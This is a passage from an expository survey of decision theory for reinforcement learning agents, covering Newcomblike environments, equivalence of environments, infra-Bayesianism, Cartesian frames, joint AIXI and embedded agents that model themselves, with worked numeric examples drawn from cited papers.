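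In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) also set the probability that the box is full equal to the policy's probability of one-boxing. They point out that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor instead predicts the action with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. An ordinary MDP can represent those versions, and the difficulty arises only when the predictor responds to the policy's probabilities rather than to the action the agent will actually take.

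An agent that cares only about expected money could ignore the difference, because in both environments a policy that one-boxes with probability p earns $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p) on average. But if the agent instead scores a point for the outcome "two boxes, full", it averages 1/4 of a point in Newcomb's problem when it chooses by tossing a fair coin, and no policy scores anything in the ordinary environment.

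In other problems, the two environments differ even under the ordinary goal. In Death in Damascus, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts the traveller will be. The traveller always dies under both deterministic policies, so in an ordinary environment that matches them, the traveller dies under every policy. But if Death has to predict by sampling from the traveller's policy, a traveller who tosses a fair coin survives half the time.

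### Equivalence over pairs of policy and history

We can include such cases by giving the environment's rule the policy as an extra input, written ν(e | h, a, π). Armstrong's definition of equivalence still works because it already compares environments for every policy and history. But testing only fixed action sequences is no longer enough, because the environment's contribution to a history's probability now depends on the policy.

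We can therefore recognise an ordinary environment by dividing the probability of each history by the probability the policy gives to the actions in it. In an ordinary environment, the result is the same for every policy that can produce the history. In Newcomb's problem, the result for "one box, full" is p²/p = p, where p is the policy's probability of taking one box, so the result varies with the policy.

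The number of other policies we need to test depends on how the environment uses the policy. If we know that each predictor draws at most one sample, then the probability of every history in a one-choice problem is a quadratic function of p, so comparing the environments at p = 0, 1/2 and 1 is enough to determine whether they are equivalent. Without a limit like this, no finite set of policies is enough, because a predictor could treat the agent differently only at a value of p we didn't test, such as exactly 0.37.

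### Responses to observations that never occur

If both boxes are transparent, the agent sees whether the million is there before it chooses. Its policy then has two parts, a response to a full box and a response to an empty one. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* considers two perfect predictors. One fills the box if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full, and the other if the agent would do so on seeing it empty.

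| Response to a full box | Response to an empty box | Predictor checks the response to "full" | Predictor checks the response to "empty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | full, $1,000,000 | full, $1,000,000 |
| One | Two | full, $1,000,000 | empty, $1,000 |
| Two | One | empty, $0 | full, $1,001,000 |
| Two | Two | empty, $1,000 | empty, $1,000 |

An agent that ignores what it sees follows the policy in the first or last row, where the predictors behave identically. They behave differently only under a policy that reacts to the box. Two ordinary environments that differ under some policy, however, also differ under one that ignores what the agent sees.

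With the predictor that checks the response to "full", an agent that always takes both boxes only ever sees an empty one. If we change only its response to a full box, so that it takes just that box, the predictor fills the box and the agent gets the million. In an ordinary environment this change would make no difference, because the agent would never use the changed part of its policy. A record of everything the original agent saw and did would not contain the part of its policy that kept the box empty, so to judge equivalence we have to compare complete policies, including their responses to observations that never occur.

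The opaque version has an ordinary environment that matches it under every deterministic policy, but the transparent version does not. The agent sees the box before acting, and an ordinary environment must give that first observation the same probability under every policy. *Belief functions and decision theory* states the general condition that the first part of a policy must determine the probabilities of everything up to that point, however the policy continues.

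### Choosing the policy as the first action

One fix is to make the choice of policy the agent's first action. An ordinary environment can respond to past actions, so it can include a predictor that fills the box with probability p after this choice, and all the earlier tests apply.

The first drawback is that the list of actions becomes much longer. With two buttons, two possible displays and five steps, a deterministic policy must specify a response in 31 situations, so there are 2³¹ such policies, or about 2 billion. If policies can randomise, there are infinitely many.

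Second, the agent must stick to its choice. If it could choose one-boxing and then take both boxes, it would get $1,001,000, and this would be a different problem. So either the environment has to carry out the chosen policy, or something has to bind the agent to it.

In an example from Everitt and colleagues, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for two-boxing. The example distinguishes two theories of rational choice. An agent following evidential decision theory treats its action as evidence about the world. It one-boxes even without the contract, because one-boxing is good evidence that the box is full, so it has no reason to sign. An agent following causal decision theory considers only what its action causes. Without the contract, it two-boxes, because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and taking both is worth $1,000 more either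 way. This agent signs if the predictor has not yet acted, because signing can then cause the predictor to fill the box, but it doesn't sign if the prediction is already made.

An agent that cannot commit to its future actions might still evaluate whole policies instead of single actions. Everitt and colleagues study this using models in which a hidden state influences both the agent's actions and its observations. Evidential decision theory then has two versions, since the agent can treat either its next action or its whole future policy as evidence about the hidden state.

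Suppose a parasite makes people fond of cats. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If it doesn't go, it may later meet a kitten. An agent that treats its whole policy as evidence notices that it plans not to pet any kitten, concludes that it is probably healthy, and skips the doctor. An agent that treats only its next action as evidence goes to the doctor. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for causal decision theory, the whole-policy and next-action versions are the same, because future actions do not cause the present state. Considering whole policies therefore doesn't lead a causal agent to one-box in Newcomb's problem.

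In their models, a causal agent's choice can also depend on more than the probabilities of histories. In Newcomb's problem, we can merge the hidden states "full" and "empty" into one without changing the probability of any action or observation, including the agent's beliefs about its own actions. Evidential agents decide as before, but a causal agent switches from two-boxing to one-boxing, because the merged model no longer fixes the box's contents before the action and includes them only as an observation that follows it. Everitt and colleagues leave open which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

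### What learning by trial and error leads to

Many reinforcement learning agents estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues study these agents in environments where rewards depend on the policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 points or nothing and the transparent box contains 5. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, one-boxing earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5.

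An agent that mostly one-boxes usually finds the box full, so when it tries two-boxing, it usually gets 15 points. It then starts to two-box more often, so the predictor leaves the box empty more often. The agent's estimates of the value of both actions fall, but its estimate for two-boxing stays 5 points higher. The agent ends up earning 5 points per round instead of the 10 it could have earned by one-boxing.

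Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that a learner of this kind can settle only on a ratifiable policy if its estimates are accurate in the limit. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem. An agent that stops experimenting can settle on one-boxing, but only because it never learns what two-boxing would earn.

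In the ordinary environment that fills the box when the agent one-boxes, the same learner would settle on one-boxing, which always earns 10 points there. Yet each policy's expected reward, 5 + 5p, is the same in both environments. A learner can therefore behave differently in two environments that give every policy the same value, because it compares actions rather than policies.

Some learners never converge. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy, and also the best one, is a fair coin toss. An agent that usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally experiments always favours one city, so it cannot converge. Agents that give similar probabilities to actions with similar estimates did better. In a variant where the best policy is to flee with probability 2/3, these agents reliably found it if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues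 also constructed a problem with three actions in which such agents almost surely never converge.

A learner could avoid these failures by estimating the value of whole policies. Bell and colleagues mention early work on this but say it isn't yet clear whether the approach is practical.

### Turning one environment into a set of ordinary ones

In infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy, a hypothesis can be a set of environments, with no probabilities for which one is real. The agent judges a policy by its expected result in the worst environment in the set.

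*Belief functions and decision theory*, part of their series on the theory, uses such a set to represent an environment that depends on the policy. For each deterministic policy, the set includes an environment in which the predictor has guessed that policy. The guess is fixed, so each of these environments is ordinary. If the agent ever acts against the guess, the interaction ends with an infinite reward, which the series calls Nirvana. For Newcomb's problem, the results are:

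| Predictor's guess | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | infinite reward |
| Both boxes | infinite reward | $1,000 |
| Worst case | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The infinite reward, which the agent never receives, ensures that an environment with a wrong guess is never the worst case. Only correct guesses then count, so the agent prefers to take one box.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gets a similar effect by removing probability. The hidden state stores the guess, and if an action contradicts it, that branch of the interaction disappears. The agent's score is a loss between 0 and 1, and the worst case is the largest expected loss. A branch that disappears adds no loss, so a wrong guess usually lowers the expected loss. The missing probability represents a logical contradiction, not the agent's death or a gap in its predictions.

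The construction works only if the agent has some chance to expose a wrong guess. In the transparent version where the predictor checks the response to a full box, consider an agent that takes one box if the box is full and both if it is empty. If the guess is "always take both", the box is empty, the agent takes both, and nothing contradicts the guess. The worst case is $1,000, the same as for always taking both, so the agent has no reason to prefer the policy that would earn a million.

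This problem does not arise if the predictor considers how the agent would respond to an empty box. If it wrongly guesses that the agent would take both boxes, it leaves that box empty, and the agent then shows that the guess was wrong by taking only one.

*Belief functions and decision theory* offers two ways to fix the failing case. One is to add a little noise to the prediction or to the agent's actions, so that the agent has some chance of exposing any wrong prediction and getting the infinite reward. Even a tiny chance of infinite reward rules an environment out as the worst case. The other is to treat exposure as possible even when its probability is zero, and to rule out those environments too.

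When contradictions only remove probability, noise takes longer to rule out a wrong guess. If a predictor with a wrong guess fills the box by mistake with probability ε, the guess goes uncontradicted for one round with probability 1 − ε and for n rounds with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.01, this probability is 0.99 after one round but less than 0.01 after 500. The agent's best policy therefore approaches the best possible result only when the problem repeats many times.

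One can also skip the ordinary environments and work directly with the probabilities of histories under each policy. *Belief functions and decision theory* proves that this always gives the policy with the best worst case, provided that changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect on the present. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, this condition allows a predictor that looks 100 rounds ahead, but not one that fills the box only for agents that would one-box forever.

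Both posts consider only deterministic policies, for which the p² problem does not arise. Extending the infinite reward to randomised policies is difficult because a single action rarely disproves a guess about probabilities. For example, if an agent takes one box, that does not disprove the guess that it would do so with probability 0.01.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, let the agent randomise and calculate the value of each policy directly, over a grid of values of p. Their boxes contain $1 and $10, and a predictor with accuracy α predicts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + (1 − α). The expected reward is

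10 × [(2α − 1)p + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

which increases with p when 10(2α − 1) is greater than 1. One-boxing is therefore best whenever α is above 0.55, only slightly better than chance. The agent chose the best policy at every accuracy they simulated, but they had told it the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

Worst-case reasoning also has a drawback in ordinary environments. In another test, the better of two options sometimes carried a risk of losing 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds had this risk but a Bayesian agent assumed that only 1% did, its median regret was 610, against 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent knew that proportion, the infra-Bayesian agent still kept avoiding the better option, and its median regret was 40, against 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

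### Rare, or only badly described?

Everitt and colleagues think problems like Newcomb's are fairly common, because employers, parents and spouses often predict behaviour better than chance, and a predictor with access to an AI's source code could do better still. Their view challenges a possible defence of the Cartesian assumption, that few environments respond to an agent's policy. Bell and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. Suppose a trial randomly assigns a car to drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers can't tell which. The trial may favour careful driving, but once people know that the cars are always careful, they cut in front of them, and journeys take longer. Bell and colleagues accept that most of a car's surroundings respond only to what it does.

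The defender can also reply that a larger state would make these environments ordinary, and for the cars this is often true. If other drivers form their opinion by watching a car, we can add that opinion to the hidden state. The car's past actions change the opinion, and the opinion changes how people drive. If the drivers watched other cars of the same type, we can treat the whole fleet as one agent. But neither change covers drivers who read how the cars work before any of the cars reached the road.

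Newcomb's predictor, like those drivers, acts before the agent has done anything. If we add its prediction to the hidden state, the environment has to start in the state "predicted one box" with a probability p that depends on the agent's policy. This fails because a POMDP has the same starting probabilities for every policy. Adding the policy itself to the state fails for the same reason, since the starting state would then have to match the agent's policy.

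A better attempt counts the predictor's sample as one of the agent's actions. Suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from the idea that the agent should perhaps assign some probability to being in this simulation. Causal decision theory might then recommend one-boxing, because one-boxing in the simulation causes the predictor to fill the box.

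We can write this as an ordinary environment with two steps. The first choice, in the simulation, determines whether the box is full, and the second determines which boxes the agent takes. If the agent one-boxes independently with probability p at each step, it one-boxes both times with probability p², as required.

However, an ordinary policy may depend on the history, so it can take one box at the first step and both at the second. This policy always earns $1,001,000, which no policy can guarantee in Newcomb's problem. To exclude it, we have to assume that the agent cannot tell the two steps apart and must use the same probabilities in both. The environment is then fixed, but "every policy" no longer includes every rule from histories to actions. The only fixed sequences left are "one box, one box" and "both, both", which are not enough to distinguish Newcomb's problem from the environment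 that fills the box when the agent takes only one box.

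## Agents that are part of the world they model

We can count a predictor's simulation as one of the agent's actions only if we know where the agent ends and its environment begins. In the environments so far, the agent and environment have exchanged only actions and observations across a fixed boundary. Even Newcomb's predictor does not alter the agent. But a real agent is a machine inside the world it acts on, and that world can drain its battery, corrupt its memory or crush it. Equivalence under all policies then covers policies the machine could never run and actions it can no longer take.

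### What the machine cannot do

Most policies are too large for any given machine. With two buttons, two displays and thirty steps, a deterministic policy needs a response for about 1.07 billion situations. At one bit each, the table of responses takes 134 megabytes. A computer with one megabyte for its program and memory can run only a tiny fraction of these policies.

This limit is harmless if the environment responds only to actions. A tiny machine that tosses a fair coin before each press gives every sequence of presses a positive probability. The probability of a history is the product of a factor from the policy and a factor from the environment, so two environments that differ under some policy also differ under this one, though it may take an astronomical number of trials to detect the difference.

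The limit matters when running a policy has side effects. Suppose a robot's computer and wheels share a battery. Two programs may choose the same action after every history, but the one that computes longer drains the battery sooner. The probability of a history then depends on more than the policy and the environment's rule for responding to actions.

Damage to the agent causes a different problem. Suppose a robot follows the policy "drive past the magnet, then turn right", but the magnet corrupts its memory so that it always turns left afterwards. The usual formula multiplies the policy's probability of turning right, which is 1, by the environment's probability of what follows, even though the robot never turns right. Redefining the action as the command to the wheels does not help, because the corrupted program never sends a command to turn right.

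Two models might match on everything that can happen and differ only on what the robot would see if it turned right after passing the magnet. History equivalence would treat them as different. We can't just delete impossible histories from the comparison, because what the magnet does to the robot is a fact about the world, and models can differ on it.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe the game is simulating them. Nothing in AIXI's environment can overwrite its policy.

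### Cartesian frames

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) starts from whole worlds instead of actions and observations. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that gives the world resulting from each pair of options. We can write it as a matrix, with the agent's options as rows, the environment's options as columns and worlds as entries.

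Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, stresses that the rows are ways the agent can be, not outputs it sends. This handles the magnet example because a row can stand for the program the robot starts with, and an entry can stand for everything that happens afterward, including the magnet's damage. Programs that differ only in how they would make the robot turn after the magnet lead to the same worlds.

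Frames can include worlds without the agent. In one of Garrabrant's examples, the agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella, but in one column a meteor strikes before the agent is born, so that column has the same world in every row.

Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if they become the same matrix, up to the order and names of rows and columns, when we keep only one copy of each set of duplicate rows or columns. Two rows are duplicates if they give the same world in every column, and two columns are duplicates if they give the same world in every row.

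For example, take the second press of the early-coin box, and let a world record only how the coin landed and what the display showed:

| Agent's option | Heads | Tails after one bounce | Tails after two bounces |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, thinking of red | heads, 1 | tails, 0 | tails, 0 |
| L, thinking of green | heads, 1 | tails, 0 | tails, 0 |
| R | heads, 0 | tails, 1 | tails, 1 |

The first two rows match, and so do the last two columns. Deleting one of each leaves:

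| Agent's option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| L | heads, 1 | tails, 0 |
| R | heads, 0 | tails, 1 |

No two rows or columns match now, so we can't reduce the matrix further. If the description of each world also included the agent's thoughts and the number of bounces, the original matrix would have had no duplicates. *Biextensional Equivalence*, a later post in Garrabrant's series, presents the relation as attractive because we only need to decide which differences between worlds to record, not which differences between agents or environments are real.

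### Whole worlds against histories

History equivalence also compares environments across all of the agent's options, but it looks only at what the agent does and perceives. The two solvent worlds show the difference:

| Robot's option | Solvent dissolves dirt | Solvent bleaches dirt |
|---|---|---|
| Spray | clean floor, clean image | dirty floor, clean image |
| Scrub | clean floor, clean image | clean floor, clean image |

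The columns differ in the first row, so they remain distinct under biextensional equivalence, even though the robot could never tell which one it was in. If we record only the robot's action and camera image, the columns become identical.

Garrabrant and colleagues define a way to coarsen a frame using any function from detailed worlds to coarser ones. In their example, an agent chooses whether to ask for chocolate, and the environment offers apples or oranges, with or without chocolate, so the frame has two rows and four columns. If the entries record only how much the agent enjoys its snack, and it likes both fruits equally, two columns are enough. Equivalent frames remain equivalent after coarsening, and frames that were not equivalent may become so.

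We can also recover history equivalence from a matrix in which each row is a policy, each column is an environment, and each entry is the probability distribution over histories that the two produce together. Two columns are identical exactly when their environments are history equivalent.

Removing rows can also merge columns. If the robot has no sprayer, only the "scrub" row remains, and the solvent columns become duplicates even when compared as whole worlds. A frame therefore compares environments under every option this agent has, rather than under every policy. But the theory gives no method for finding these options. It assumes from the start that the agent can choose freely among them, even if the agent is a program that will certainly scrub.

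Frames also leave out probabilities. The early-coin box has the same matrix whether its coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time, although the two versions produce different histories. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities over the environment's options and a theory of utility to later work.

A frame must assign a world to every pair of agent and environment options, which is awkward if the environment contains an exact copy of the agent. If the agent and its copy each have two choices, with the agent's as rows and the copy's as columns, half the entries in the matrix are worlds in which identical programs choose differently. We could treat both copies as one agent with two rows and one column, but the theory does not require this.

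### Joint AIXI

Another approach is to predict the agent's actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, which uses a single universal mixture for the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Each hypothesis νᵢ gives probabilities for both. To evaluate an action a after history h, joint AIXI adds the action to its evidence and weights each hypothesis by

wᵢ × νᵢ(h, a) ÷ Σⱼ wⱼ × νⱼ(h, a)

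where wᵢ is the prior weight. A hypothesis that expected the action gains weight, so joint AIXI treats its next action as evidence, as evidential decision theory does.

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under hypothesis A, the agent presses L with probability 0.9 and the display always shows 1. Under hypothesis B, it presses L with probability 0.1 and the display always shows 0. The agent's press doesn't affect the display under either hypothesis, so an ordinary mixture of the two environments assigns probability 1/2 to seeing a 1, whatever the agent presses. The joint mixture assigns it probability 0.9 after L and 0.1 after R. If a 1 is worth a point, joint AIXI presses L.

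If B is changed so that it also expects L with probability 0.9, its rule for the display stays the same, so the old and new versions of B are history equivalent. But the joint mixture's probability of a 1 after L falls from 0.9 to 0.5. History equivalence is therefore no longer enough to make two hypotheses interchangeable in a mixture, because they must also give the agent's own actions the same probabilities.

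Wyeth and Hutter mention a variant that removes each hypothesis's predictions about actions before mixing. This variant predicts a 1 with probability 1/2 in both examples, and it makes history-equivalent hypotheses interchangeable again. They also show that the probability it gives any series of percepts is at least a fixed fraction of the probability AIXI's mixture gives that series.

The joint mixture lacks this guarantee, even in a very simple environment where each percept repeats the action before it. For some action sequences, the joint mixture's probability for the correct percepts falls to zero as the run gets longer. AIXI's mixture always gives them a probability above a fixed positive number, because its hypotheses include the copying environment and don't have to predict the actions.

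Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 solves part of this problem. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled joint mixture learns to predict the percepts of any deterministic environment in the class, whatever the actions, if the interaction never ends. This covers the copying environment, so the unscaled mixture's trouble there is that it keeps assigning some probability to the interaction stopping, not that it expects the wrong percept. Rescaling removes that probability, which would be a mistake if the agent might die.

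It is unknown whether the rescaled version also learns environments with randomness, but Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely. They also don't know how joint AIXI would perform, because their negative result lets an adversary choose the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence. They consider the worst case because joint AIXI's planning is harder to compute than any hypothesis in its class, so the agent can't rely on having a correct hypothesis about itself.

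### Actions the agent is sure it will not take

If a model that predicts the agent's actions gives an action probability zero, its prediction of what would follow that action is undefined. Joint AIXI avoids this because its mixture gives every finite history a positive probability. But its prediction after a very unlikely action comes from whichever hypotheses gave that action a high probability, however strange they are.

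*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls a joint description of agent and environment a universe. Suppose a machine really gives 0.6 points for pressing button L and 1 point for pressing button R. An agent assigns probability 0.99 to a universe in which it always presses L and gets 0.6 points. It assigns the remaining 0.01 to a universe in which it presses each button half the time, getting 0.6 points for L and none for R.

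When the agent considers pressing R, it rules out the first universe, which gives R probability zero. Only the second universe remains, where the agent expects no reward from R, so it presses L forever. All its predictions about what actually happens come true, and it never discovers that R gives more reward.

In a sense, the agent's beliefs do include the truth, because a machine that pays 1 for R and a machine that pays nothing for R form the same universe when the agent always presses L. Both give every history the same probability. Equality between universes compares environments only under the agent's own policy, as Murjani and Patel's relative equivalence does. This equality agrees with history equivalence if the universe gives every action a positive probability after every history, since the universe's probabilities then determine the environment's rule.

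*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that this trap can arise with any deterministic policies in any environment, because the policies can be best responses to beliefs that experience never contradicts. Ordinary Bayesian agents have the same problem, but it may be worse for agents that model themselves, because they can treat any departure from their habits as evidence that they are in a bad universe. More exploration could correct these beliefs, but it could also destroy the agent.

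### Why AIXI cannot model another AIXI

AIXI's hypotheses include only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that approach the true value and never decrease. No program can approximate AIXI's own policy this way. As a program improves its estimates of two actions' values, the action that looks better may change repeatedly, so the program sometimes has to lower a probability it has already raised. The probabilities in an environment that contains another AIXI depend on that AIXI's policy, so the environment falls outside the class of hypotheses. AIXI gives it no prior weight, and the theorem that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth doesn't apply.

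Adding the missing environment to the hypotheses can start a loop. If we add the first agent's policy to the second agent's hypotheses, the second agent's best policy may change. We then have to add that new policy to the first agent's hypotheses, which may in turn change the first agent's policy. The hypothesis class therefore has to contain the agents that reason with it.

Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, allow an agent to model a world that contains the agent itself. Programs can query the oracle about whether a program that uses the same oracle outputs 1 with more than a given probability. A program could query whether its own probability of outputting 1 exceeds 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 exactly half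 the time and the answer is consistent.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adapts these oracles to agents that model themselves, and proposes an alternative oracle that answers questions about the universal mixture's predictions. With either oracle, the hypothesis class contains universes inhabited by agents that use the mixture. These agents' predictions of themselves and one another then converge to the truth along the history that actually occurs. A reflective oracle may reassign the probability lost to programs that never finish. The alternative doesn't, but it requires all agents to share one prior and to plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

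### Copies

These agents also treat their actions as evidence about other agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the paper's rewards, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Suppose an agent thinks the other player is an exact copy with probability q, and otherwise cooperates half the time regardless of what the agent does. Suppose also that it expects to cooperate with probability 1/2 in either case, so its choice does not change q. Its expected rewards are:

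- **Cooperate:** 2q + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 + q
- **Defect:** q + (1 − q) × 2 = 2 − q

The agent cooperates if q is above 1/2. An agent that treated its choice as independent of the other player's would expect 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it would defect for every q.

Both agents predict that each player cooperates half the time, and they differ only in how they connect the two predictions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that if an agent's prior treats its policy and its environment as independent, it behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. So two models of a world with copies may not be equivalent even if their separate predictions about the agent and about everything else match.

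A prior that favours short programs always connects the agent and its environment. A program can use the same subroutine for the agent and for something in its environment, which makes such universes shorter to describe. The paper proves that the connection can be arbitrarily strong, whichever programming language is used to measure program length.

Two agents may make the same predictions but hold different beliefs. For example, a prior that strongly connects policies with environments can produce the same average predictions as one that treats them as independent. Agents with these two priors behave alike if they only maximise expected reward, but according to the paper, they may behave differently if they use their beliefs to guide exploration.

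Causal decision theorists would reject the case for cooperating because the agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice. The paper replies that the causal calculation treats the choice as an intervention from outside the universe, even though the agent's deliberation is part of the universe. Even if both sides agree on the probability of every history, they still disagree about which action to choose.

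### Agents that can change

The paper leaves out agents whose policies are modified by themselves or by the environment. A universe could describe the robot and its magnet, since it assigns probabilities to the damaged robot's turns as it does to any other event. But an agent that plans its whole future replaces those probabilities with a policy it assumes it can follow at every step, so it plans to turn right after the magnet even if its model predicts that it will turn left.

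Another agent in the paper chooses only its next action and uses its model to predict its later actions, so it could foresee the effect of the magnet. However, the paper proves that an agent with a fixed planning horizon may never learn to act optimally by its own model, even if the truth is among the model's hypotheses.

None of these agents can be computed exactly, and they must all use the same oracle. Practical versions would probably lack a hypothesis that exactly describes their own universe, and nobody knows how much of the theory would still hold for them.

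Orseau and Ring went further in 2012 and described an agent as only a collection of bits in the computation that runs the universe. The environment can overwrite those bits like any others, so damage to the agent needs no special treatment. But Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.
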